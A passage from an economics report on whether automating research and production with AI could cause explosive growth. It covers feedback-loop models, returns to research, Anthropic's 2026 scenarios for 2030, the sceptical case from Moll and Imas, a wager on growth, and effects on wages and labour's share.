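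In the economic loop, AI raises output in the rest of the economy, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which raise output again. Growth accelerates if the extra output makes the machines better as well as more numerous.

The research organisation Forethought divides the process into better software, better chip designs and more chips. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each could keep AI progress accelerating by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip designs and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than estimates from data, but their order is plausible. A second chip factory makes about as many chips as the first, whereas a second team of researchers may rediscover much of what the first team found.

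### When quality rises with output

The simplest case is an economy in which machines do all the work, so that Y = AK, and quality rises with output:

A = A₀Y^ω.

When output rises by 1 per cent, quality rises by ω per cent. Output grows at the growth rate of quality plus that of the capital stock, so

growth of Y = ω × (growth of Y) + sA − δ,

which gives

growth of Y = (sA₀Y^ω − δ)/(1 − ω).

If ω is between zero and one, growth rises with output, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. If ω is one or more, the feedback is too strong for the formula to hold. Investment must also exceed depreciation at the start, or the economy shrinks. The table assumes, as in earlier examples, that people save 21 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year and capital is initially worth three years of output.

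| ω | Growth at the start | Years until growth passes 20% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 17 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 58 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 181 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 2,035 | 2,480 |

In the last row, growth is still below 3 per cent after 500 years. A proof that a model has a singularity is therefore little help in predicting the next century without an estimate of how strong the feedback is.

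### When ideas get harder to find

The strength of the feedback depends on research. Economists often describe research with the equation

growth of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β.

E is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast, so this ratio measures the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimate the ratio at about one third for the economy as a whole. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent.

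Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so E rises in proportion to A and

growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

The table shows what happens if the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year and λ is one.

| Returns to research (λ/β) | Years taken by each doubling | Outcome |
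|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | Progress fades |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Steady growth |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 … | Infinite after 3.4 years |

With returns below one, ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows, and this cancels the technological loop.

The economic loop can make up for low returns. In the Cobb-Douglas economies described earlier, technology that is 1 per cent better eventually raises both output and capital by 1/(1 − α) per cent, where α is capital's share of income. If machines do all the research, the extra capital also means more research. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, growth then becomes explosive if

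returns to research > 1 − α.

Returns have to exceed two thirds when capital earns a third of income, but only one third when it earns two thirds. If machines can do all the work, α is effectively one and any positive returns suffice, which is why the economy in the first table explodes however small ω is. Natural resources that earn 5 per cent of income raise the requirement only to 0.05, provided that other inputs can replace them as easily as the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes.

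Something like this loop seems to have operated for most of human history. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which people have the role that machines have here. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, and population growth did accelerate over the long run. The loop stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. It could restart with machines, because firms can turn extra output into more machines.

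### How much automation is enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of both loops together. It models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. The version applied to AI has four kinds of work: making goods, research on AI software, research on computer hardware, and all other research. AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the chips and of the software. In each sector, AI does some fraction of the tasks that would otherwise need people.

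Suppose that fraction is 10 per cent everywhere, and AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Research effort in each field then rises by 0.1 per cent. Returns to research are about 5 in hardware and 1 in software, so chips eventually get 0.5 per cent better and software gets 0.1 per cent better. Output rises by about 0.15 per cent, partly because AI makes more goods and partly because other research raises productivity, and the extra output pays for 0.15 per cent more chips. Together these changes add another 0.75 per cent to AI labour. The next round adds 0.56 per cent, and later rounds keep getting smaller, so AI labour ends up about 4 per cent higher than it started.

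If AI did 15 per cent of the tasks, each round would be larger than the one before. Growth becomes explosive when 1 per cent more AI labour leads, after one round, to more than another 1 per cent. Slides of an earlier version, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, give the condition in numbers:

5 × hardware + 1 × software + 1 × goods + 0.5 × other research > 1,

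where each word stands for the fraction of that sector's tasks done by AI.

| Sector | Returns to research | Share of tasks AI must do if it works in this sector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research | 0.825 to about 1.3 | 77% with the high estimate; all would not be enough with the low one |
| Making goods | – | 100% |
| Other research | 0.32 | All would not be enough |

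The figures for hardware and other research come from Bloom and colleagues. For software, the low estimate comes from the chess program Stockfish and the high one from other kinds of software. Including labour's share of income in the condition, which the slides put at 0.6, raises the weight on other research from 0.32 to about 0.5, because higher productivity leads to more capital.

If AI does the same fraction of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent is enough for explosive growth, and 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give these figures in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later summary of the 2026 paper. Both figures count only tasks that AI takes over from people, and exclude the many that ordinary machines already do.

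The drafts differ more in emphasis than in result. The question in the 2025 title is whether automating AI research is enough, and the answer depends on which software estimate is right. The 2026 paper covers combinations of automation across any network of research sectors. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. By the weights in the slides, that 5 per cent adds about 0.33 to the sum, enough to take it past one even with the low software estimate. The later summary also takes its software returns from a study of language models by Ho and colleagues.

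The summary puts the effect of automating a hardware research task at ten times that of automating a task in goods production, which looks like a slip. Under the weights in the condition, it is five times. Ten is the ratio of hardware research to other research.

Hardware affects the result most, but the estimate of its returns is the least certain. The figure of 5 comes from chips improving about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce grew. Trammell and Korinek note that this ratio measures returns correctly only if the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. Chip makers have relied on advances in optics, chemistry and software. If the true returns were 1, AI would have to do 29 per cent of tasks in every sector instead of 13 per cent.

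Software estimates have a similar weakness. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and finds that progress is probably faster, which implies returns above one. But the computing power available for experiments was also growing rapidly. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, returns to the researchers' own work were lower than estimated, and a small reduction would be enough to put them below one.

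### What bottlenecks do to the loops

The 13 per cent threshold also depends on a Cobb-Douglas formula for combining tasks, in which σ is one. If σ is below one, AI labour loses value as it becomes abundant, which Davidson and colleagues call endogenous dampening.

Complementarity between tasks can stop an explosion very early. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of the tasks in every sector, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. At first, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of 1.5 per cent, so growth is explosive. By the time AI labour has grown by about 60 per cent, that further increase has fallen to 1 per cent and growth is no longer explosive. After AI labour has grown tenfold, it is below 0.2 per cent.

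Further automation can keep the loop going. In this example, the response stays at 1 per cent if AI does 38 per cent of tasks by the time AI labour has grown tenfold, and 66 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The initial threshold is therefore much less important than it seems, because with bottlenecks, sustaining the loop depends on whether AI can keep taking over tasks as quickly as AI labour accumulates. Data on the first 13 per cent would be of little help in predicting that.

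Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth either. When the sum is just above one, each round of feedback is only slightly larger than the last. Davidson and colleagues note that output might then take many decades to diverge. The six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks and starts well above the threshold.

### Data as a by-product of production

Machines can also improve without anyone doing research. A delivery company that runs self-driving vans collects data on every trip and can use it to train better vans. *Data-Driven Automation* models this kind of learning. In the model, the productivity of machines at a task rises with D^η, where D is all the data the economy has ever produced by doing that task. Old data never loses its value, but η is between zero and one, so each extra batch of data helps less than the one before.

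The model's main result on growth is that data and capital can produce only finite growth separately but produce a singularity together. The mechanism is easiest to see in an economy where machines already do everything. The table below assumes that η is 0.5, the initial stock of data equals 25 years of output, and saving and depreciation are as before.

| What accumulates | Growth at the start | Growth, year 25 | Growth, year 40 | Output, year 40 |
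|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 2% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| Capital only | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.2 |
| Both | 4% | 11% | 34% | 86 |

If the number of machines is fixed, each year's data adds proportionally less to the existing stock, and growth fades. If quality is fixed instead, machines produce more machines and their number grows at a constant rate. When both accumulate, more machines produce more data, which makes each machine more productive and lets the economy build more of them. Output in this example becomes infinite after 48 years. As that date approaches, quality (A) rises with output (Y) according to A = Y^ω, where ω is one third.

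In the full model, people still do some of the tasks at first, and σ doesn't have to be above one, as it does in Nordhaus's model. Firms may at first use machines and people as complements, but machines become good enough to take over one task after another.

The singularity result assumes that tasks are symmetric, meaning that machines learn all of them equally well from the same amount of data. It also rules out spillovers, so data from driving vans can't help a machine drive a forklift. The paper treats the absence of spillovers as the pessimistic case, since shared data would speed up learning. Symmetry is a more favourable assumption, because in practice some tasks, such as rare surgical operations, produce little data. The paper's analysis without capital accumulation finds that the last human tasks disappear very slowly.

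A stronger assumption is that machines keep getting more productive for as long as data accumulates. The paper bases this on the finding that language models make fewer errors as training data grows. It also assumes that productivity rises as errors fall, which it acknowledges is a substantial assumption. A machine that almost never makes mistakes may not work much faster than one that makes a few. If productivity levelled off, the economy would go back to making more machines of the same quality, and growth would settle at a constant rate.

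### When machines do only the research

Office work and research may be easier to automate than physical production. If so, AI could do nearly all research for a time while factories, hospitals and building sites still need people. Trammell and Korinek find that this might not transform growth.

In such an economy, output can't rise much faster than the productivity of its workers allows, so the capital available for research rises only in proportion to technology. The feedback loop is then as weak as the one for software on fixed chips, and explosive growth needs returns to research above one. With returns of one third, automated research can't sustain steady growth unless the population grows. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

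Growth could still rise sharply during the transition. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips had been doubling every ten months. At that pace, if all the chips were used for research, total research effort could grow tenfold in under three years. With returns of one third, a tenfold rise in effort eventually makes technology about 2.2 times as productive as it would have been. Spread over 20 years, that would add almost 4 percentage points to annual growth.

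Returns could also be higher for machines than they have been for people. A company can run many copies of its best system, whereas expanding a human workforce means recruiting less able researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that returns would be about three fifths, not one third, without this decline in average ability. A larger computer can also work as a single larger mind, without the communication needed between people in a larger research team. Neither argument shows that returns would exceed one across the economy, though in software they may already be close to one.

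### Limits on automated research

Some steps of research may still need people. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, argues that the bottleneck is research taste, or judging which questions are worth pursuing. If choosing questions takes a scientist one day in five, machines that do everything else can make the scientist at most five times as productive. As with other weak links, this limit disappears if AI also learns to choose the questions.

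Computing power may be a more lasting limit. A researcher with an idea for a better AI model has to test it, often by training a model, and a million artificial researchers would still have to share the available chips. If ideas and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, better software can't speed up research on its own. The technological loop then runs only as fast as firms can build chips and power stations, and most of the acceleration has to come through the economic loop. The estimates from AI companies discussed earlier are consistent with either easy substitution between researchers and computing power or no substitution.

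Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* similarly criticizes most work on explosive growth for ignoring the practical constraints of running an AI laboratory. Even people who expect automation soon accept that some of these constraints matter. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thinks a model could train its own successor without human help within a year or two, but expects this to be harder for the most advanced models because they cost so much and depend on the work of so many people.

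Other experiments take time no matter how many researchers or chips are available. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. If every advance depends on the result of the one before, extra researchers can bring technological growth closer to a maximum rate but not past it. Trammell and Korinek point out that better technology might raise the maximum, for example if simulations replaced some of the trials, but nobody knows by how much.

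Learning from production can also limit growth. If machines need data from real hospitals and building sites, and those still depend on human labour, the supply of data grows only as fast as the economy. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the same kind of learning leads to a singularity because machines eventually take over production as well.

Faster research may also reduce the reward for doing it. A firm that invents a better product earns high profits until a rival invents an even better one. If AI makes innovations arrive ten times as often, each inventor has a tenth of the time to recover the cost. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason. The effect would be weaker if AI also made research much cheaper, or if governments paid for it.

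Automated research could still lead to explosive growth indirectly, by inventing the robots and other machines that production needs. Trammell and Korinek think this is likely to matter in practice, since machines that can do all human work are possible in principle and faster research would bring them sooner. Once machines could do both research and production, returns to research of one third, or even much lower, would be enough for explosive growth.

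## Calibrated scenarios and the dispute over timing

A model can show that growth would explode without showing when. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year, and a researcher at the company advises people to plan for an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Cunningham (2025) collects such forecasts and finds that economists mostly expect far less growth than people inside the AI industry do. In 2026 economists on several sides of this argument stated their positions in numbers and dates, and one of them bet 40,000 dollars.

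### Two early forecasts

Davidson concluded in 2021 that economic history did not rule out explosive growth before 2100. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a task-by-task calculation to estimate that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, puts Acemoglu's forecast at around 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year.

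Both forecasts are now dated. The debate has moved from 2100 to the 2030s, and Davidson and colleagues have since replaced the general growth models with their sector-by-sector analysis of feedback. Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents could carry out long assignments. His method has lasted better than his inputs. Anthropic's economists use essentially his formula, but in their most cautious scenario the same 0.7 per cent gain arrives in six years instead of ten.

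### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for AI's effects on the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic published the paper in September through its Anthropic Institute, and its companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers try their own assumptions. Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory are Anthropic economists, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Charles Jones has been a paid Anthropic employee, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Anthropic sells AI and gains if people expect it to matter, but the paper includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters and attaches no probability to any of the three.

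In the model, output comes from many tasks that replace one another poorly, with σ at 0.5. Each performance of a task counts separately, so AI can review some contracts while lawyers review the rest. AI either helps a worker or does the task alone, in which case the work passes from labour to capital. To a first approximation,

productivity gain = labour's share × tasks AI can do × fraction of them done with AI × gain per task.

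In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57 per cent rise in productivity on the task. GDP rises by 8.3 per cent, more than twice as much, because automated work needs machines. The capital stock ends up 13.8 per cent larger than without AI, which accounts for about two thirds of the extra output.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
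|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of these done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
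| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, meaning the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. Korinek and colleagues estimate, mainly from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, that AI could do about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. They assume that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Over three and a half years, that share would have to triple in the modest scenario and rise 21-fold in the extreme one.

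Growth of 15 per cent in this model is a transition rather than the start of a singularity, because it comes from moving cognitive work to machines, and that work eventually runs out. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, capital stayed available at today's return and all displaced workers found other work, the model's equations imply that GDP would be about seven times its no-AI level. At the extreme scenario's growth rate, GDP would take more than a decade after 2030 to reach that level.

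Some of the omissions make the scenarios too cautious. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Research gets faster only because its budget grows with GDP, and it can't speed up automation, so even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent larger by 2030. They also leave out improvements in how well machines do tasks that were already automated before 2024. A faster computer or a better lathe therefore adds nothing in the model unless it takes over work from a person.

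### Finding new jobs and building new capital

In the model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations, which employ 62 per cent of workers. As AI takes over their tasks, the people it displaces have to look for jobs as electricians, carers or drivers, and the model tracks that search month by month. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves between the two groups. Searching outside one's own group is 17 per cent as effective as searching inside it, and Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one. Cognitive wages also fall slowly, so firms lay people off instead of paying them less. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030.

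Displaced workers' search for new work reduces output as well as employment. If they found new work immediately, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 43 per cent above its no-AI level under the same equations, instead of 32 per cent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate the figures for job search precisely, because AI hasn't yet displaced many people.

The model's results also depend on how quickly investors provide machines. In the central case, investors supply 3 per cent more capital when the yearly cost of renting it rises by 1 per cent. Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with other values.

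| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental cost | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Capital stock, extreme | Net return on capital, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21% | +34% | 10.3% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +32% | +56% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37% | +67% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +43% | +82% | 6.5% |

The central value of 3 is half a long-run estimate by Benjamin Moll and two colleagues, but it is higher than the value that five years of saving at historical rates would support. Korinek and colleagues defend it by noting that automated office work mostly needs computers, which firms finance on world markets and install within a year or two. Electricity supply may not expand that quickly. With a value of 1, the extreme scenario loses a third of its gain. If growth shrank in proportion, it would still be about 11 per cent a year by 2030, so slow investment alone doesn't rule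 out double-digit growth. Slow investment matters even more for wages, which can end up lower than they would be without AI.

### Thinking in levels of income

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make the best-argued case against fast growth in the near future, though they accept that AI itself is advancing explosively. They think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that it isn't a forecast. They also note that Anthropic's own model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. This is weak support for their view, because the scenario has no probability attached and may still be the likely one.

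They concede the theory at once. A growth model of the kind they teach to undergraduates, with ordinary-looking numbers, produces an explosion when capital replaces labour. Their objection is that most people who predict such growth haven't worked out how rich it would make everyone. They suggest choosing a level of income first and then converting it into a growth rate. Doubling in 15 years, for example, requires

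2^(1/15) − 1 = 4.7 per cent a year.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Growth can't jump to a new rate immediately, so growth in the later years must exceed the average. If growth rises in a straight line from 2 per cent, it must reach about 7.5 per cent for income to double in 15 years.

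The arithmetic is a good check on careless forecasts, but a number that is hard to imagine can still be possible. Two centuries of growth at 2 per cent make a country more than 50 times richer, which few people in 1800 would have believed. A different check comes from a survey in which Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but not how fast the economy would grow. In the model, the median respondent's answers imply growth of 5.3 per cent by 2030. That is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, though a quarter of respondents gave answers that imply about 10 per cent or more.

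Some sceptics think even 4 to 5 per cent is too high. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that American output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth slowed, and thinks even matching that rate would be a good result for AI.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five things that must all be true for AI to bring double-digit growth soon. The most basic is that automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. They suspect that people in the AI industry see their own work changing and assume that everyone else's is changing as quickly. According to a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues use, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025, most of them for only a few tasks. Moll and Imas also reject comparing AI to a million extra workers, because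 a new worker can do every part of a job, whereas a system that does nine tenths of it still needs a person for the rest.

People must also keep spending most of their money on what machines make. This fails if they want goods that need messy human work or scarce materials, or goods they value partly because a person was involved. Imas calls this last group the relational sector in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubted that people serving one another could ever be a big part of the economy. A large relational sector would slow growth through Baumol's cost disease. If output of automated goods grows by 20 per cent a year and all other output stays flat, the economy grows by 14 per cent while automated goods make up 70 per cent of spending, but by 4 per cent once their share falls to 20 per cent. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*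 (2026) makes the related criticism that the Anthropic scenarios and similar work explain how AI could raise productivity but seldom what people would want the extra output for.

Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in making it. When workers lose income to automation, that income goes to the owners of capital, so total demand falls short only if the owners neither spend nor invest it. The writer Martin Ford is therefore only partly right to worry that an economy without jobs would run out of buyers because workers are also customers, an argument Imas discusses in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Investment is the more serious doubt. By default, Epoch AI's automation model, GATE, predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself calls extremely unlikely. To make the predictions less extreme, Epoch AI added versions in which investors are unsure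 how far automation can go and developers can't capture all the value of their research.

Moll and Imas also require that AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much of the value that AI creates. This looks like the least important of the five conditions. An attack that stopped a tenth of the economy for a month would reduce that year's output by 0.8 per cent, and repeated losses of that size would lower the level of output but not its growth rate. Attacks would do more lasting harm if they deterred firms from using AI.

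Finally, AI has to make technology advance explosively by automating research. As the analysis of feedback loops showed, whether it can depends on the returns to research, which are uncertain, and on the steps that still need people, chips or time.

Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five must hold. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario passes 15 per cent with almost no help from automated research, with no robots, and with people still doing 70 per cent of tasks without AI. Sustaining such growth for decades would need much more, but their claim is about the next 10 to 15 years. The number of conditions also proves less than it seems to, because they are not independent. Five independent conditions with an 80 per cent chance each would all hold only about a third of the time, but an AI that could automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate research too.

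### The bet

In August 2026, shortly before the essay appeared, Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak from a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The fast-growth side staked 60,000 dollars against 240,000, so it profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

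The odds are only a rough guide to each side's beliefs. They imply that MacAskill's side put the probability above 20 per cent and the other side put it below. Winnings are also worth less to people in an economy that has just become 15 per cent richer, so MacAskill's side should have wanted somewhat better odds than its beliefs alone would require.

The bet tests a narrower claim than the one in the essay. Growth of 10 per cent every year from 2027 to 2033 would nearly double incomes and prove Moll and Imas wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. He would narrowly lose it under Anthropic's extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so their 15.4 per cent is an ordinary increase of 16.6 per cent, or about 16 per cent per person.

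### What technology firms' investment implies

The companies building data centres have staked far more. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from 155 billion dollars in 2022 to 381 billion in 2025, with 755 billion forecast for 2026. The paper's estimate for 2027 is 1,090 billion, equal to 3.4 per cent of American GDP, though the firms spend some of it abroad.

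Wachter and Wachter assume that firms invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself, and ask how productive AI must become for this spending to make sense. Output in their AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α)K^α,

where z is productivity and α is capital's share of income. With this formula, the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to z. A firm that wants 2.7 times as much capital must therefore expect productivity to be 2.7 times as high.

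Investment must rise much more than capital because the firm has to close the gap quickly. For example, a firm with 100 servers, a fifth of which wear out each year, buys 20 a year to maintain that number. To have 270 servers in two years, it must buy more than 100 a year. Wachter and Wachter use a more careful version of this reasoning to find that the spending planned through 2027 implies a 2.7-fold boom in the AI sector's productivity.

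They then assume an even chance of another boom of the same size in each of two later years. Simple arithmetic gives results close to theirs if the AI sector starts at about 3 per cent of the economy.

| Further booms | Chance | AI sector's output | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 7.3 times | 19% | 18% |
| Two | 25% | 20 times | 56% | 38% |

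The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030, but its introduction puts the top case, which Wachter and Wachter call the singularity, at about 40. Over four years, the abstract's range would add 1.2 to about 12 points to annual growth. Growth doesn't stay explosive even in the top case. On that case's expected path, GDP grows by 200 per cent by 2050, or about 4.7 per cent a year, which is again close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

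Only the bottom of this range comes from investment data. The even odds of further booms are an assumption used to represent complete uncertainty. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* likewise treats the 5-point case as the most useful benchmark, but warns that even this case depends on strong assumptions about market power and the cost of expanding quickly.

Investment is also evidence only of what firms expect. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026), the spending may be the largest misallocation of capital in history unless productivity nearly triples. Firms may also build data centres partly to take customers from one another, in which case a profitable investment adds less to the economy than it earns for its owner. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates that data-centre spending has so far raised American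 GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the country imports most of the equipment.

### Where the forecasts part

Changing one input at a time in the Anthropic model gives a rough idea of which disagreements matter before 2030. The table starts from the substantial scenario and assumes that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, so its first figure is slightly higher than the published 8.3 per cent.

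| Change to the substantial scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +9% |
| AI does 30% of tasks, not 12% | +25% |
| Productivity gain per task is 123%, not 57% | +11% |
| 90% of AI work needs no person, and no new human tasks appear | +12% |
| Capital is available without limit at today's return | +11% |
| Tasks replace one another better (σ is 0.9, not 0.5) | +9% |

The speed of automation affects the result far more than anything else in the table. Bottlenecks, which dominate the long-run theory, hardly affect it, because machines are only about 50 per cent more productive than people at the work they take over. Bottlenecks may also slow automation itself, but the model takes the pace of automation as given. Investment lags have little effect when automation is slow but a large one when it is fast, as in the extreme scenario, where the results range from 21 to 43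 per cent.

Jones's work shows how much the results depend on these inputs. Coey cites a projection from Jones and Tonetti in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Six months later, Jones co-wrote a paper with a scenario in which it is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Both models have weak links, but the earlier projection extends the past pace of automation, while the later scenario is based on the assumption that AI breaks with that pace.

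Whether to expect such a break depends partly on beliefs held before looking at AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that these starting beliefs, rather than views about AI itself, keep the two groups apart even when they have an incentive to agree. Suppose that some new AI achievement is five times as likely if explosive growth is near as it is otherwise. Someone who began with a 1 per cent chance of explosive growth should move to about 5 per cent, and someone who began at 30 per cent should move to about 68 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to about 63.

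Economic data could eventually resolve the dispute over timing, but not soon. Anthropic's three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027.

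## What happens to labour's share and to wages

In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is about a third higher than it would be without AI, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. Korinek and colleagues calculate that labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 per cent, which offsets almost all of what workers would gain from the larger economy. Workers' total earnings depend on both the size of the economy and labour's share of it, so neither fast growth nor a falling labour share alone determines whether wages rise or fall.

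Discussions of automation often run together capital per worker, capital's share of income and the wage. More capital per worker can raise or lower capital's share, and the wage depends on output as well as on labour's share:

wage = labour's share × output per worker.

If output per worker rises a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 6 per cent, the wage rises tenfold.

### How the wage depends on σ

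As the CES formula showed earlier, more effective capital per worker raises capital's share if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one. The wage follows a different rule. If workers' own productivity, B, stays constant, then

growth of the wage = (1/σ) × growth of output per worker.

More capital therefore raises the wage at any finite σ. The hundredfold example above assumes that σ is 2. Wages then grow at half the percentage rate of output, so they rise by a factor of 10, the square root of 100.

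The table uses the same economy as before, in which capital starts with a third of income, the number of workers is fixed, and effective capital then rises a hundredfold.

| σ | Output | Labour's share | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 99.5% | 2.2 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 67% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 17% | 4 times | 40 times |
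| Infinite | 34 times | 2% | unchanged | 100 times |

The top row shows the future Keynes expected for the owners of capital. Machines become so plentiful that their owners lose 98 per cent of their income, and nearly all income goes to workers. Nordhaus's accelerating economy corresponds to σ at 2, where labour's share vanishes instead. Wages rise in both cases. Trammell and Korinek stress that in Nordhaus's case wages rise quickly because capital becomes immensely plentiful and still complements labour a little. In the simulated economy with σ at 1.25, labour's share has fallen to 8 per cent by year 70, but wages are growing by 39 per cent a year.

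### Why wages and the return on capital can't both fall

Better technology produces extra income, and somebody has to receive it. Nordhaus credits Herbert Simon with an early version of this argument: in the standard model, a falling rate of profit and the impoverishment of workers cannot happen together. Korinek and colleagues use an approximate form of the same rule. With labour's share at 60 per cent,

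0.6 × change in the wage + 0.4 × change in the rental cost of capital = productivity gain.

In the substantial scenario, the wage would end up about 5.5 per cent above its no-AI path if the rental cost of machines stayed the same. But investors are slow to supply enough machines, so the rental cost rises by 4.6 per cent. With that increase, the wage gain would be only 1.9 per cent if displaced workers found jobs immediately.

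The wage can also fall. Suppose AI takes over work at which it is barely cheaper than people, so productivity rises by just 0.1 per cent, while demand for machines raises their rental cost by 1 per cent. By the rule above, the wage then drops by 0.5 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". When a task is automated, its whole wage bill goes to capital, even if the firm saves little by switching, and the displaced workers have to find other work when equipment is expensive.

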